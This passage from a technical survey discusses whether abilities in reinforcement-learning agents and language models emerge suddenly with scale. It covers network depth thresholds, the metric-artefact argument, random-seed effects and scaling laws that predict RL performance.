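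The humanoid's behaviour changed along with its score. In the open environment, the 4-layer agent fell over or threw itself towards the target, while the 16-layer agent walked there upright. In the U-Maze, where a wall blocks the way, the 64-layer agent struggled to get around the wall and collapsed, but the 256-layer agent learned to vault over it. Another deep agent sat on the wall and wriggled across. d’Oleire Uquillas describes the vaulting as unanticipated in the Princeton blog post *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, and says it got the agent to the goal faster than walking around the wall.

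The vault is therefore a rare case where both senses of "emergent" seem to apply, since it was an unplanned strategy and appeared only in the deeper networks. But the evidence is a set of pictures from individual runs, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the agents vaulted.

Scores tended to jump at a "critical depth", which was 8 layers for the Ant Big Maze and 64 for the Humanoid U-Maze. This seems to fit Wei and colleagues' definition, but for some tasks it is hard to check whether the jump could have been predicted from smaller networks. The main experiment used depths of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. A jump at 8 layers leaves only one smaller network, which is too few to extrapolate a trend, and a jump at 16 leaves two. The Humanoid U-Maze allows the best check because it has four smaller networks before the jump.

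Performance in that maze kept improving at 256 and 1,024 layers. The largest run took 134 hours, compared with about three for a 4-layer network. Only the critic had 1,024 layers in that run. The researchers kept the actor at 512 because its training broke down at 1,024.

### Depth and width

Wei and colleagues measure scale by weights and compute, both of which increase when a network gets more layers or wider ones. Wang and colleagues compared these two changes on three tasks and found different effects. Widening the layers helped, but a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better on all three tasks than the widest 4-layer network, which had 2,048 units per layer.

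The 8-layer network was much smaller than the wide 4-layer one. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. By Wang and colleagues' count, the wide 4-layer network has about 35 million weights, and one with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million. Some of the more capable agents therefore had fewer weights than the less capable ones.

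Depth in particular may matter because, as Wei and colleagues suggest, a task that needs a certain number of reasoning steps in sequence may need at least a proportional number of layers. Something similar could hold for finding a way through a maze. In one maze, where the agent must start by moving away from its goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall stood in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the actual route.

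### Better exploration or greater capacity

A deeper network might do better because it can represent more complicated policies, or because it explores more and so gets better data to learn from. Wang and colleagues separated these explanations by training three networks side by side. One, the collector, acted in the environment and saved its experience. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that saved experience.

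When a deep network collected the data, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. Both learners had the same data, so the difference must have come from the networks themselves. When a shallow network collected the data, both learners did about equally badly. Good performance therefore required both good data and a deep learner.

This suggests how a jump might arise. An agent that learns slightly better reaches new places, and the new data lets it learn more and explore further. Below some depth this process may never start, so a modest increase in capacity could make a large difference. The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't test it. A test would need collectors and learners of many intermediate depths to show where the process starts.

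When the agent could learn only from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, making the network deeper sharply lowered performance in two of three environments and helped slightly in the third. Depth can still help an agent that can't explore, as it did for the deep learner in the three-network experiment. The drops may have occurred because the recorded data was less suitable, or because deep networks need a steady supply of fresh experience.

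### Why earlier studies found gradual gains

Earlier studies had mostly concluded that widening networks worked better than deepening them. *SimBa* (2024) recommended widening the critic by default and found that enlarging the actor tended to reduce performance. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) made larger critics work, but only with carefully chosen techniques to keep training stable. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) notes that some researchers had warned against making networks too deep.

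Much of the difference comes from the training method. When Wang and colleagues added layers to SAC and TD3, two standard methods that learn from their own estimates as the DQN did, the agents performed no better or got worse. Two methods that imitate the agent's own past successes also failed on Humanoid and Ant Big Maze at every depth, although one improved with depth at pushing objects.

Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how such training breaks down. They first tested image classification, where deep networks learned well while the labels stayed fixed. When the researchers periodically reshuffled the labels, only shallow networks recovered, and only partly. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem because the data changes whenever the policy does. On two Atari games, deep networks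 trained with a method related to DQN's scored badly, and the error signal reaching their layers almost vanished.

Extra shortcut connections and a different optimizer each prevented the collapse. An agent with both did better than the original in 90 percent of 57 Atari games. Unstable training can therefore explain why added depth did nothing in earlier work, but not why depth helps once training is stable.

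Small networks also produce poor targets for their own training. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, trained a second, passive network to fit the targets that the main network produced. When the main network was narrow, the passive one made larger errors on new data, even if it was wide. Large batches worsened the problem for narrow networks by fitting them more closely to bad targets. The contrastive objective avoids this problem because its targets are actual events. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that larger batches helped their deep networks and barely affected the 4-layer ones.

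The choice of tasks also mattered. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work typically used tasks on which small networks already had some success. On such tasks, a larger network can only improve an ability that small networks already have.

### Thresholds that move

Later work suggests that the number of layers needed for a task depends heavily on how the agent learns. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrastive objective with one that predicts when the agent will reach its goal. Their agents also improved with depth, so the effect isn't limited to one objective. But on the Arm Push Easy task, 4 layers were enough to reach a score that took 16 with contrastive learning.

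They also tried a version whose objective was only to reach the goal, not to stay there. As the humanoid's network went from 4 to 32 layers, its success rate rose from under 40 percent to 100 percent, while its time at the goal stayed close to zero. It had learned to lunge at the target and fall over. Wang and colleagues' 4-layer humanoid did much the same, but lunging alone doesn't show that a network is shallow, because a deep one will also do it if the objective favours it.

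Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, looked at falls more closely. They studied tasks in which a fall ends the run, and found that the usual contrastive method gives a run cut short by a fall as much weight as a long, safe one. Their correction weights each run by

1 − 0.99^(number of steps before the failure)

A fall after 20 steps gets a weight of 0.18, and one after 200 steps gets 0.87. They also biased the actor toward actions that its estimates rated as safer, which accounted for most of the improvement. With these changes, 8 layers matched or beat 64 layers of the original method on every task in their depth comparison. Their tasks had a more slippery floor than Wang and colleagues' did, and some of the humanoid's joints were weaker. Depth still helped on the hardest tasks, and in the Humanoid U-Maze their agent kept improving as layers were added, up to 256.

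Changes to the network can have a similar effect. *ANCRe* (2026) let the network learn where to place its shortcuts, and in a test based on Wang and colleagues' setup, a 16-layer network did at least as well as an ordinary 64-layer one. The ordinary network therefore can't have needed all 64 layers to represent the policy. Some of them presumably just made a good policy easier to find. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) kept the depth the same but had the agent plan several actions at once, which more than doubled the average time at the goal.

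The Humanoid U-Maze is the best case for a threshold that extrapolation would miss. But SAC, with a network of ordinary size, learned faster there at first, and the 64-layer contrastive agent only caught up to a comparable level. The jump at 64 layers is therefore specific to contrastive learning in this maze and doesn't show that a network needs that depth to get through it.

This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' definition, which allows thresholds to move, but it makes a critical depth much less useful for predicting what a different agent can do. Someone who saw only the contrastive results might have concluded that shallow agents were years away from solving the maze, even though a standard method already did about as well.

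### How many runs

Wang and colleagues ran the main experiment with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance events. They used only three seeds for most of the other experiments, including the one with the collector. These runs are enough to establish a rise from 12.6 steps to 649, but not to show that a smaller network could never learn the task.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained language models of several sizes with ten seeds each and tested whether they could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models learned to do so, while others of the same size never did. At 160 million weights and above, all ten models of each size succeeded, so the larger models were more likely to acquire the ability.

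If the same is true of the robots, a network may look incapable only because its training runs happened to fail. If each run had a 20 percent chance of succeeding at some depth, five runs would all fail about 33 percent of the time, and three runs would all fail about 51 percent of the time.

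## Whether sudden emergence is an artefact of the metric

The robots that Wang and colleagues trained improved in jumps at certain depths, and language models seem to improve in jumps at certain sizes. Both jumps are in scores that researchers chose, and the curve might have risen gently if they had scored the same behaviour differently. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of score explains many of the reported cases in language models. They define emergence as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, which is slightly stricter than Wei and colleagues' definition.

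### A smooth ability and a sharp score

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Schaeffer and colleagues start from the premise that performance on each token improves smoothly with size. Earlier research had found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls along a regular curve as models grow. For illustration they use

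loss per token = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of weights, and c and α are constants (α is negative). The chance that the model picks the right token is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too.

The next premise is that the reported score is a sharp function of this chance. Many tests give a model one point if the entire answer is right and nothing otherwise. If the answer has L tokens, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then

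accuracy = (chance of the right token)^L

For a long answer, the chance of getting every token right stays near zero while the chance per token improves a great deal, and then it climbs steeply. The climb comes from raising the chance per token to the power of the number of tokens, and doesn't require anything unusual to happen inside the model.

The last premise is that a better metric would have made the improvement predictable. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer. For an answer of L tokens, it is roughly L × (1 − chance of the right token), so it falls in proportion to the error per token. Someone who plotted it for the small models would have seen them improving and could have extended the trend to the large ones. If all these premises hold, the sudden jump is an artefact of the metric.

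### Ten in a row

Suppose that an answer has ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance of ten in a row | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 is a large improvement, but it barely shows in the middle column, and a small test can hide it completely. On a test of 100 questions, a model at 0.50 has a 91 percent chance of getting every one wrong, and researchers would probably report that it lacks the ability.

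The same numbers apply to an agent that is rewarded only if it takes ten correct actions in a row. Its average return rises from 0.11 to 0.90 as its share of correct actions rises from 0.80 to 0.99. A graph of the return alone would make it look as if the agent had suddenly learned the task.

The agent, however, learns from the reward itself, whereas a language model in its main phase of training receives a correction at every token, whatever score researchers apply afterwards. If the agent begins by choosing at random between two actions at each step, it will succeed only about once in 1,024 episodes. The DQN had a more severe form of this problem in Montezuma's Revenge. A sharp reward can therefore cause a real delay in learning, and rescoring the agent's behaviour afterwards won't remove that delay.

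A smooth score is also harder to find for an agent than for arithmetic. Researchers can score a sum by counting the wrong digits, but in most games nobody can say which individual actions were correct.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew, but scoring the same answers by token edit distance showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

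Four models are weak evidence that a curve is smooth, especially as the largest is 26 times the size of the next. Three-digit addition, another well-known case, allows a rough check. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite scores of 1 percent at 6 billion weights, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If each answer were three tokens long, with independent errors, the chance of getting each token right would be the cube root of the score, or about 22, 43 and 93 percent. That is a gain of about 22 points over the first doubling in size and 50 over nearly four more. Real answers don't divide into tokens so neatly, but by this measure the models improved no faster during the apparent jump than before it.

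The broader evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for comparing language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence for any model on any task. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for over 92 percent of the cases in Jason Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. Exact string match gives a point only if the output is identical to the target. Multiple choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

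Multiple choice grade can produce a jump from a single token. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

The 92 percent figure is not decisive, because BIG-Bench may score most of its tasks by these two metrics. Most of the jumps would then fall under them even if the choice of metric had no effect. A better test is to rescore the same model's outputs on the same task with a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA, whose outputs were public, and the jumps it showed under multiple choice grade disappeared under the Brier score.

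The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In small networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild photographs appeared abruptly. Networks that read handwritten digits showed a similar jump when they had to get several digits in a row right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show how often this has happened, because the researchers chose the metrics to produce jumps.

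Chance may also account for some cases. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give 88,000 combinations in which to find a jump, though the researchers put the number at about a million. They wrote that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in their work should be read as claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) question whether the underlying progress is always smooth. They trained more than 30 language models and plotted the models' results on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

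On eight benchmarks, the models improved steadily from the start. The other four were two collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights all stayed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Because models of different sizes followed the same curve, the threshold seems to depend on loss rather than size. If a developer trains every model on the same amount of text, larger models reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size.

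To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions in two continuous ways. The probability that the models gave to the right option also began to rise only below the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25 percent:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model can improve its score by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses, without learning any correct answers. This weakens the LaMDA result too, since some of its smooth improvement may have come from the same drop in confidence.

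Performance starts to improve at a loss of 2.2 and then climbs gradually, so the finding is better evidence for unpredictability than for sharpness. A researcher who had only seen models with losses above 2.2 would have had a flat line to extrapolate, even with a continuous score. The researchers did not rescore the word problems, so the flat stretch there could still come from giving no credit for partly correct solutions. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

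Berti and colleagues describe another case, in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The change at that threshold appeared in the loss itself, which is a very smooth metric.

Another of their counterexamples, French-to-English translation, is weaker. Performance improved suddenly under BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching phrases, but Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that BLEU is also a sharp metric. It multiplies together the scores for one-, two-, three- and four-word matches, so a translation with no four-word match can score zero however many of its words are right.

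### When the whole task has to work

Even if an all-or-nothing score created the jump, that score may be the one that matters. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a robot that performs nine of ten steps correctly may still drop the plate. For the person using such a system, a rise in the score from 0.11 to 0.90 makes it useful.

Berti and colleagues make a related complaint about token edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 scores well because only one digit is wrong, yet it is off by 7,000. They argue that the metric measures resemblance to the right answer rather than skill at arithmetic.

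That is a fair point about what the score means, but the score may still predict well. Edit distance changes before accuracy does, so a forecaster can track it and then convert it into the accuracy that users care about. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They do not dispute the gain in usefulness, only that it had to come as a surprise.

The conversion can also turn slow progress into fast progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) asks how long a task a model can complete at a given rate of success, assuming that its accuracy per step is constant and that it never corrects a mistake. Rearranging the formula for ten in a row gives

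number of steps = ln(success rate) / ln(accuracy per step)

A system with an accuracy of 0.90 per step can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 0.99 the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 0.999 about 693. The last improvement, of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has been growing exponentially. If the error per step shrinks by a constant factor each year, task length grows by about the same factor, even though a graph of accuracy per step would look almost flat.

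All of these conversions assume that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. If a model gets 80 percent of its tokens right because it answers 80 percent of the questions perfectly and gets every token wrong on the rest, its accuracy on ten-token answers is 0.80, not the 0.11 calculated by assuming independence.

For agents, by contrast, multiplying the success rates of separate steps often overestimates success on the whole task, because an early mistake can make later steps harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80 percent of the time. If errors were independent, it would complete all four about 41 percent of the time. If it does so only 10 percent of the time, something about the longer task must be causing the additional failures. Researchers can therefore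 test the metric argument for agents by measuring the success rate of each step separately and checking whether the product matches the success rate for the whole task.

### Choosing the score beforehand

A smooth score helps a forecaster only if someone picks it before the jump. After the largest model has learned to add, it is easy to find a score that was improving all along. Beforehand, there may be several candidates, some rising and some flat, and no way to tell which one predicts the ability. If nobody has thought of an ability yet, there is no test for it to rescore.

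Scores can be hard to predict even on known tests with known answers. In a follow-up to the metric argument, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why this is so for multiple-choice tests. They found that a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong options as well as the right one, because the grade depends on both. For example, a model might raise its probability for the right option from 0.30 to 0.40 and still lose the point if its probability for one wrong option has risen from 0.25 to 0.45.

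In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often the predictions would work by checking whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as pre-training loss fell. It did on 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

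Most of these irregularities are not emergence, so the 61 percent does not estimate how common sudden abilities are. Some may disappear with better experiments. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models, apparently because their losses were too similar, but showed one in another group with a wider range of losses. Still, the count undermines the idea that behind every jump is a smooth curve that a careful researcher would eventually find.

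### Two groups of training runs

Most graphs of performance against size show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models 200 times at each network size, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many network sizes, some runs could handle the longer numbers and others mostly couldn't, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually.

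Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. With one run at each size, a researcher might easily see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that the ability appears at the middle size. Another researcher with different seeds might place it one size earlier or later. The average over 200 runs, however, would rise in an almost straight line. In a separate counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose curve looked like a sudden breakthrough and another whose curve was nearly linear, though both used the same data and settings.

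The split doesn't come from the metric. When the researchers replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, the two groups remained. So the jump in a single run can be real, even though the probability of a jump changes smoothly.

There was also a real threshold. Networks with a single layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were. In the experiments that varied depth, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with only one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

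The researchers looked for the same pattern in larger models by resetting the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to random values and training it further on mixtures of news and exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the text, the runs of the model with half a billion weights split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion weights reached that level. This is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond toy problems, but the groups differed mostly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

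Averaging across models can also hide thresholds. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 released models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But a curve fitted to all the models would look gradual even if each family crossed a threshold at a different size.

### The jumps at critical depth

Wang and colleagues scored their robots by time spent near the goal. Once a robot can reach the goal, its score rises smoothly as it arrives sooner or stays longer. Before that it gets no partial credit, so a robot that gets stuck at the last corner of a maze scores zero, as does one that never leaves the start.

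A humanoid that has to walk to its goal must complete many strides in a row. Suppose the goal is 20 strides away and a fall ends the attempt. If each stride succeeds 80 percent of the time, the humanoid arrives in about 1 percent of attempts. At 90 percent it arrives in 12 percent, at 95 percent in 36 percent and at 99 percent in 82 percent. Its balance could therefore improve steadily with network depth, and the time it spends near the goal would still rise sharply.

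Another experiment by Wang and colleagues hints at this kind of hidden progress. They trained the four-legged robot only on goals at most 3 units away, then tested it on goals between 4 and 6 units away, around the bend of a U-shaped maze. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest goal, those with 16 had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest one. The improvement looks more gradual when the goals vary in difficulty. If the researchers had tested only the farthest goal, the 4-layer and 16-layer networks might have looked equally incapable.

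Researchers could easily rescore the main experiment by how far each robot got along the route to its goal, measured around any walls. Smoother scores already exist for reinforcement learning, but rescoring might not remove the jumps. The metric argument relies on regular curves measured in language models, which learn from a fixed body of text. These robots gather their own data, and the feedback between learning and exploration could produce a real jump in skill, which would show up under any reasonable score.

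The metric did not produce the humanoid's change from falling to walking, because how researchers score a finished agent can't affect how it moves. (The training objective can, as it did for the deep humanoid that learned to lunge.) But describing a gait as "falling" or "walking" also imposes a threshold. A humanoid that stays up for two strides is labelled as falling and one that stays up for fifty as walking, but there may be a smooth progression between them that pictures from a few depths don't capture. Counting the strides before each fall would show whether the change is gradual.

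The 256-layer humanoid's vault over the wall is harder to explain this way, because a humanoid that completes only half a vault hits the wall. The results on random seeds are more relevant here. If someone trained a hundred 64-layer runs, perhaps a few would also learn to vault, and the share of vaulting runs would rise gradually with depth, but five runs per depth are too few to tell.

### The dispute in 2026

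By 2026, few researchers defend either extreme. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), summarising research on predicting test results, says that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, says to check the metric first and considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds up when the metric, the selection of test questions and the prompt are changed. It also recommends looking for a mechanism inside the network, for example by disabling the parts that seem responsible to see whether the ability disappears.

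Some think the shape of the performance curve doesn't settle whether an ability is emergent. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, holds that an ability is emergent, as in physics or biology, if it arises from the interaction of many simple units and can't be derived from their individual behaviour. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter definition from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who require evidence that the network's internal organisation has changed in a way that allows a simpler description of what it does. An ability could be emergent in this sense even if performance improved smoothly. This kind of emergence may be more interesting scientifically, but it has little bearing on whether anyone could have predicted the ability.

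Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the arithmetic, and probably right that all-or-nothing scoring hid steady improvement in many of the BIG-Bench cases. They were less convincing in suggesting that a better metric would generally have made abilities predictable. Du and colleagues' flat lines and Zhao and colleagues' split runs both remain under continuous scoring. A forecaster can address split runs by training more seeds, but a flat line calls for some other early sign of progress. It is still unclear whether the critical depths in reinforcement learning reflect jumps in skill or only in score, because telling them apart would require a measure of how far the failing robots got.

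## Predicting large training runs from small ones

Large training runs are expensive, so developers try to predict their results from small ones. This works well for a language model's loss, which follows a regular curve, but an agent's return need not follow one. The return depends on how the game awards points, and game designers have no reason to award them in proportion to how hard it is to train an agent.

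### Why game scores rise unevenly

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use StarPilot, a simple shooting game, to illustrate the problem. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level, and being hit ends the episode early. Reaching an average return of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

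A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose the agent beats each enemy with the same probability and the game ends the first time it fails. It will beat an average of 4 enemies at 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. The step from 90 to 95 percent is half as large as the step from 80 to 90 but adds twice as many enemies. The bonus at the end of the level makes the rise even steeper. A forecaster who had seen only the weaker agents would probably underestimate the stronger ones.

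### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues dealt with this by measuring an agent's intrinsic performance, which is the least compute needed to train a network of any size from the same family to the same return. If reaching a return of 15 takes at least 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, then every agent with a return of 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶, even if its own training used far more.

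Measured this way, the results for networks of different sizes fit a single formula:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of weights and E is the number of interactions with the environment. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted separately for each environment. With unlimited experience, the term containing E disappears and intrinsic performance grows as a power of network size, while with an unlimited network it grows as a power of experience. The formula fitted three video games, a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits when the researchers left out the earliest part of training.

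The formula can help choose the network size for a given amount of compute. The best size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the environment, so with ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.5 to 6 times as large. The formula can also estimate how much experience a larger network would need to match an existing one. By this estimate, an infinitely wide network would match the largest StarPilot agent's final return after about half as many interactions.

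Developers can't forecast an agent's return from intrinsic performance alone. If they spend ten times as much compute in the most efficient way, intrinsic performance rises tenfold by definition, but they have to look up the corresponding return on the learning curves of agents they have already trained. If the best agent so far has a return of 20, they can't look up the intrinsic performance of an agent with a return of 25.

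Some games have another measure that does follow a simple curve. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or gets nothing, Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes falls as intrinsic performance to the power of −0.40 in the easy mode. An agent that fails on 10 percent of levels would fail on about 4 percent with ten times the compute. For Dota 2 they used a rating based on match results, although the curve fit poorly at the highest ratings.

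### The cost of a given return

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, also predicted costs, but for methods that learn action values from their own estimates, as the DQN did. Many researchers had thought that such methods scaled too erratically to predict. One important setting is the updates-to-data ratio, the number of times the training procedure adjusts the weights for each new step of experience. The DQN's was one quarter. For a given target return, the researchers found that

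experience needed = minimum + (β / ratio)^α

Suppose the minimum is 200,000 steps, β is chosen so that the other term is 400,000 at a ratio of 1, and α is 0.5. The agent then needs 600,000 steps at a ratio of 1 and 400,000 at a ratio of 4. The higher ratio saves a third of the experience but requires 1.6 million adjustments instead of 600,000. Developers can choose a ratio based on whether experience or computation is more expensive for them. Time on a robot, for example, usually costs more than time in a simulator.

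The researchers fitted such curves for three training methods on 12 simulated tasks, most of which involved controlling a body. Curves fitted without the two largest budgets predicted the best ratio for those budgets fairly accurately. The researchers also found that the best batch size and learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) fall predictably as the ratio rises. However, they kept the network size fixed and left tests over several orders of magnitude of compute to later work.

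### A tournament for single-player games

In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way to predict performance itself in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used Elo ratings, which are also used to compare chess players, and trained agents to play StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with increasingly dangerous levels.

Both games have only one player, so the researchers simulated a tournament. They set aside 1,024 versions of each game and had every agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a version won that contest, and a tie counted as half a win. They calculated the ratings that best fit the win rates, setting the rating of an agent that moves at random to zero.

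A contest depends only on which return is higher, so winning by one enemy counts as much as winning by the 10-point bonus. This removes much of the unevenness in StarPilot's scoring. It is a practical use of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics.

The best rating at each level of compute followed a straight line when the researchers plotted it against the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute added about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. What that means depends on the convention, since an Elo point has no fixed size. Under the usual one,

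chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Zheng and colleagues equate a gap of 80.2 points with a win rate of 61.34 percent, and the formula gives the same figure. By that formula, a lead of 241 points means winning about 80 percent of the contests, and a lead of 224 points means about 78 percent. Neither figure measures how much higher the agent's return is.

### Tests at 10 and 100 times the compute

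The researchers fitted the lines to training runs that used between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations. The smallest runs used about as much arithmetic as the Breakout agent needed just to choose its moves. The researchers then trained agents with 10 and 100 times as much compute as the largest run.

| Game | Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in the prediction |
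|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | 40.8 too high |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | 44.5 too low |
| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | 80.2 too high |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | 80.9 too high |

These predictions are good for such a long extrapolation. A similar line fitted to average return extrapolated less accurately in StarPilot, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs.

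Still, both predictions at 100 times the compute were too high. In Craftax, with the network size that the researchers' formula recommended at each budget, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the agent's rating by 123 points instead of 224. This means it would beat the agent trained with a tenth of the compute in about 67 percent of contests instead of 78 percent. The line may be starting to flatten, or the recommended settings may no longer have been the best ones. The researchers tried only one network size per game at this scale, so we can't tell which.

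The Craftax agent nevertheless set a record of 54.0 percent on the benchmark, up from a previous best published result of 20.6 percent. It also trained on 135 billion frames, about 34 times as many as the earlier agent, because the aim was to make the best use of compute rather than to use fewer frames.

The researchers had also used small runs to choose the settings for the large ones. At each compute budget, they compared 196 combinations of learning rate, batch size and network size. They concluded that when the training budget grows tenfold, the network should take about 2.7 times as much compute to run and train on about 3.7 times as much experience. Making such a forecast for a new game requires a similar search first, and the resulting line applies only to that game and training method.

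### Larger networks that do worse

Although the line in Craftax is smooth, the ranking of two network sizes reversed at smaller scales. Zheng and colleagues found that the larger network did better with 10¹⁴ operations, worse with 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again with 10¹⁵. A developer who had tested only the first two budgets might have concluded that larger networks waste compute as budgets grow.

The researchers traced this to the game's rules. On most levels of Craftax, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door is always open, but it is in the middle of a mountain and hard to reach. Agents first learned to fight. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, they learned to go through the door and stopped fighting, although fighting still earned rewards. Since they were replacing one skill with another, they didn't need a larger network to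 hold both. The smaller network had the advantage because it uses less compute per step, so it can be trained on more gameplay with the same total compute.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had described a similar problem in theory. Because an agent gathers its own data, it gets more practice at skills that already earn rewards and improves at them further, while getting little practice at others. It can end up learning one skill at a time, with a plateau in performance before each new one, even when it would do better to learn several together.

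Zheng and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, supported by counts of how often agents defeated enemies and entered the dungeon. It led them to doubt that every environment has a scaling law. If changing one door can reverse the effect of network size, a game with many such choices might not produce a usable trend. They tested only A2C, so a different training method might avoid the problem.

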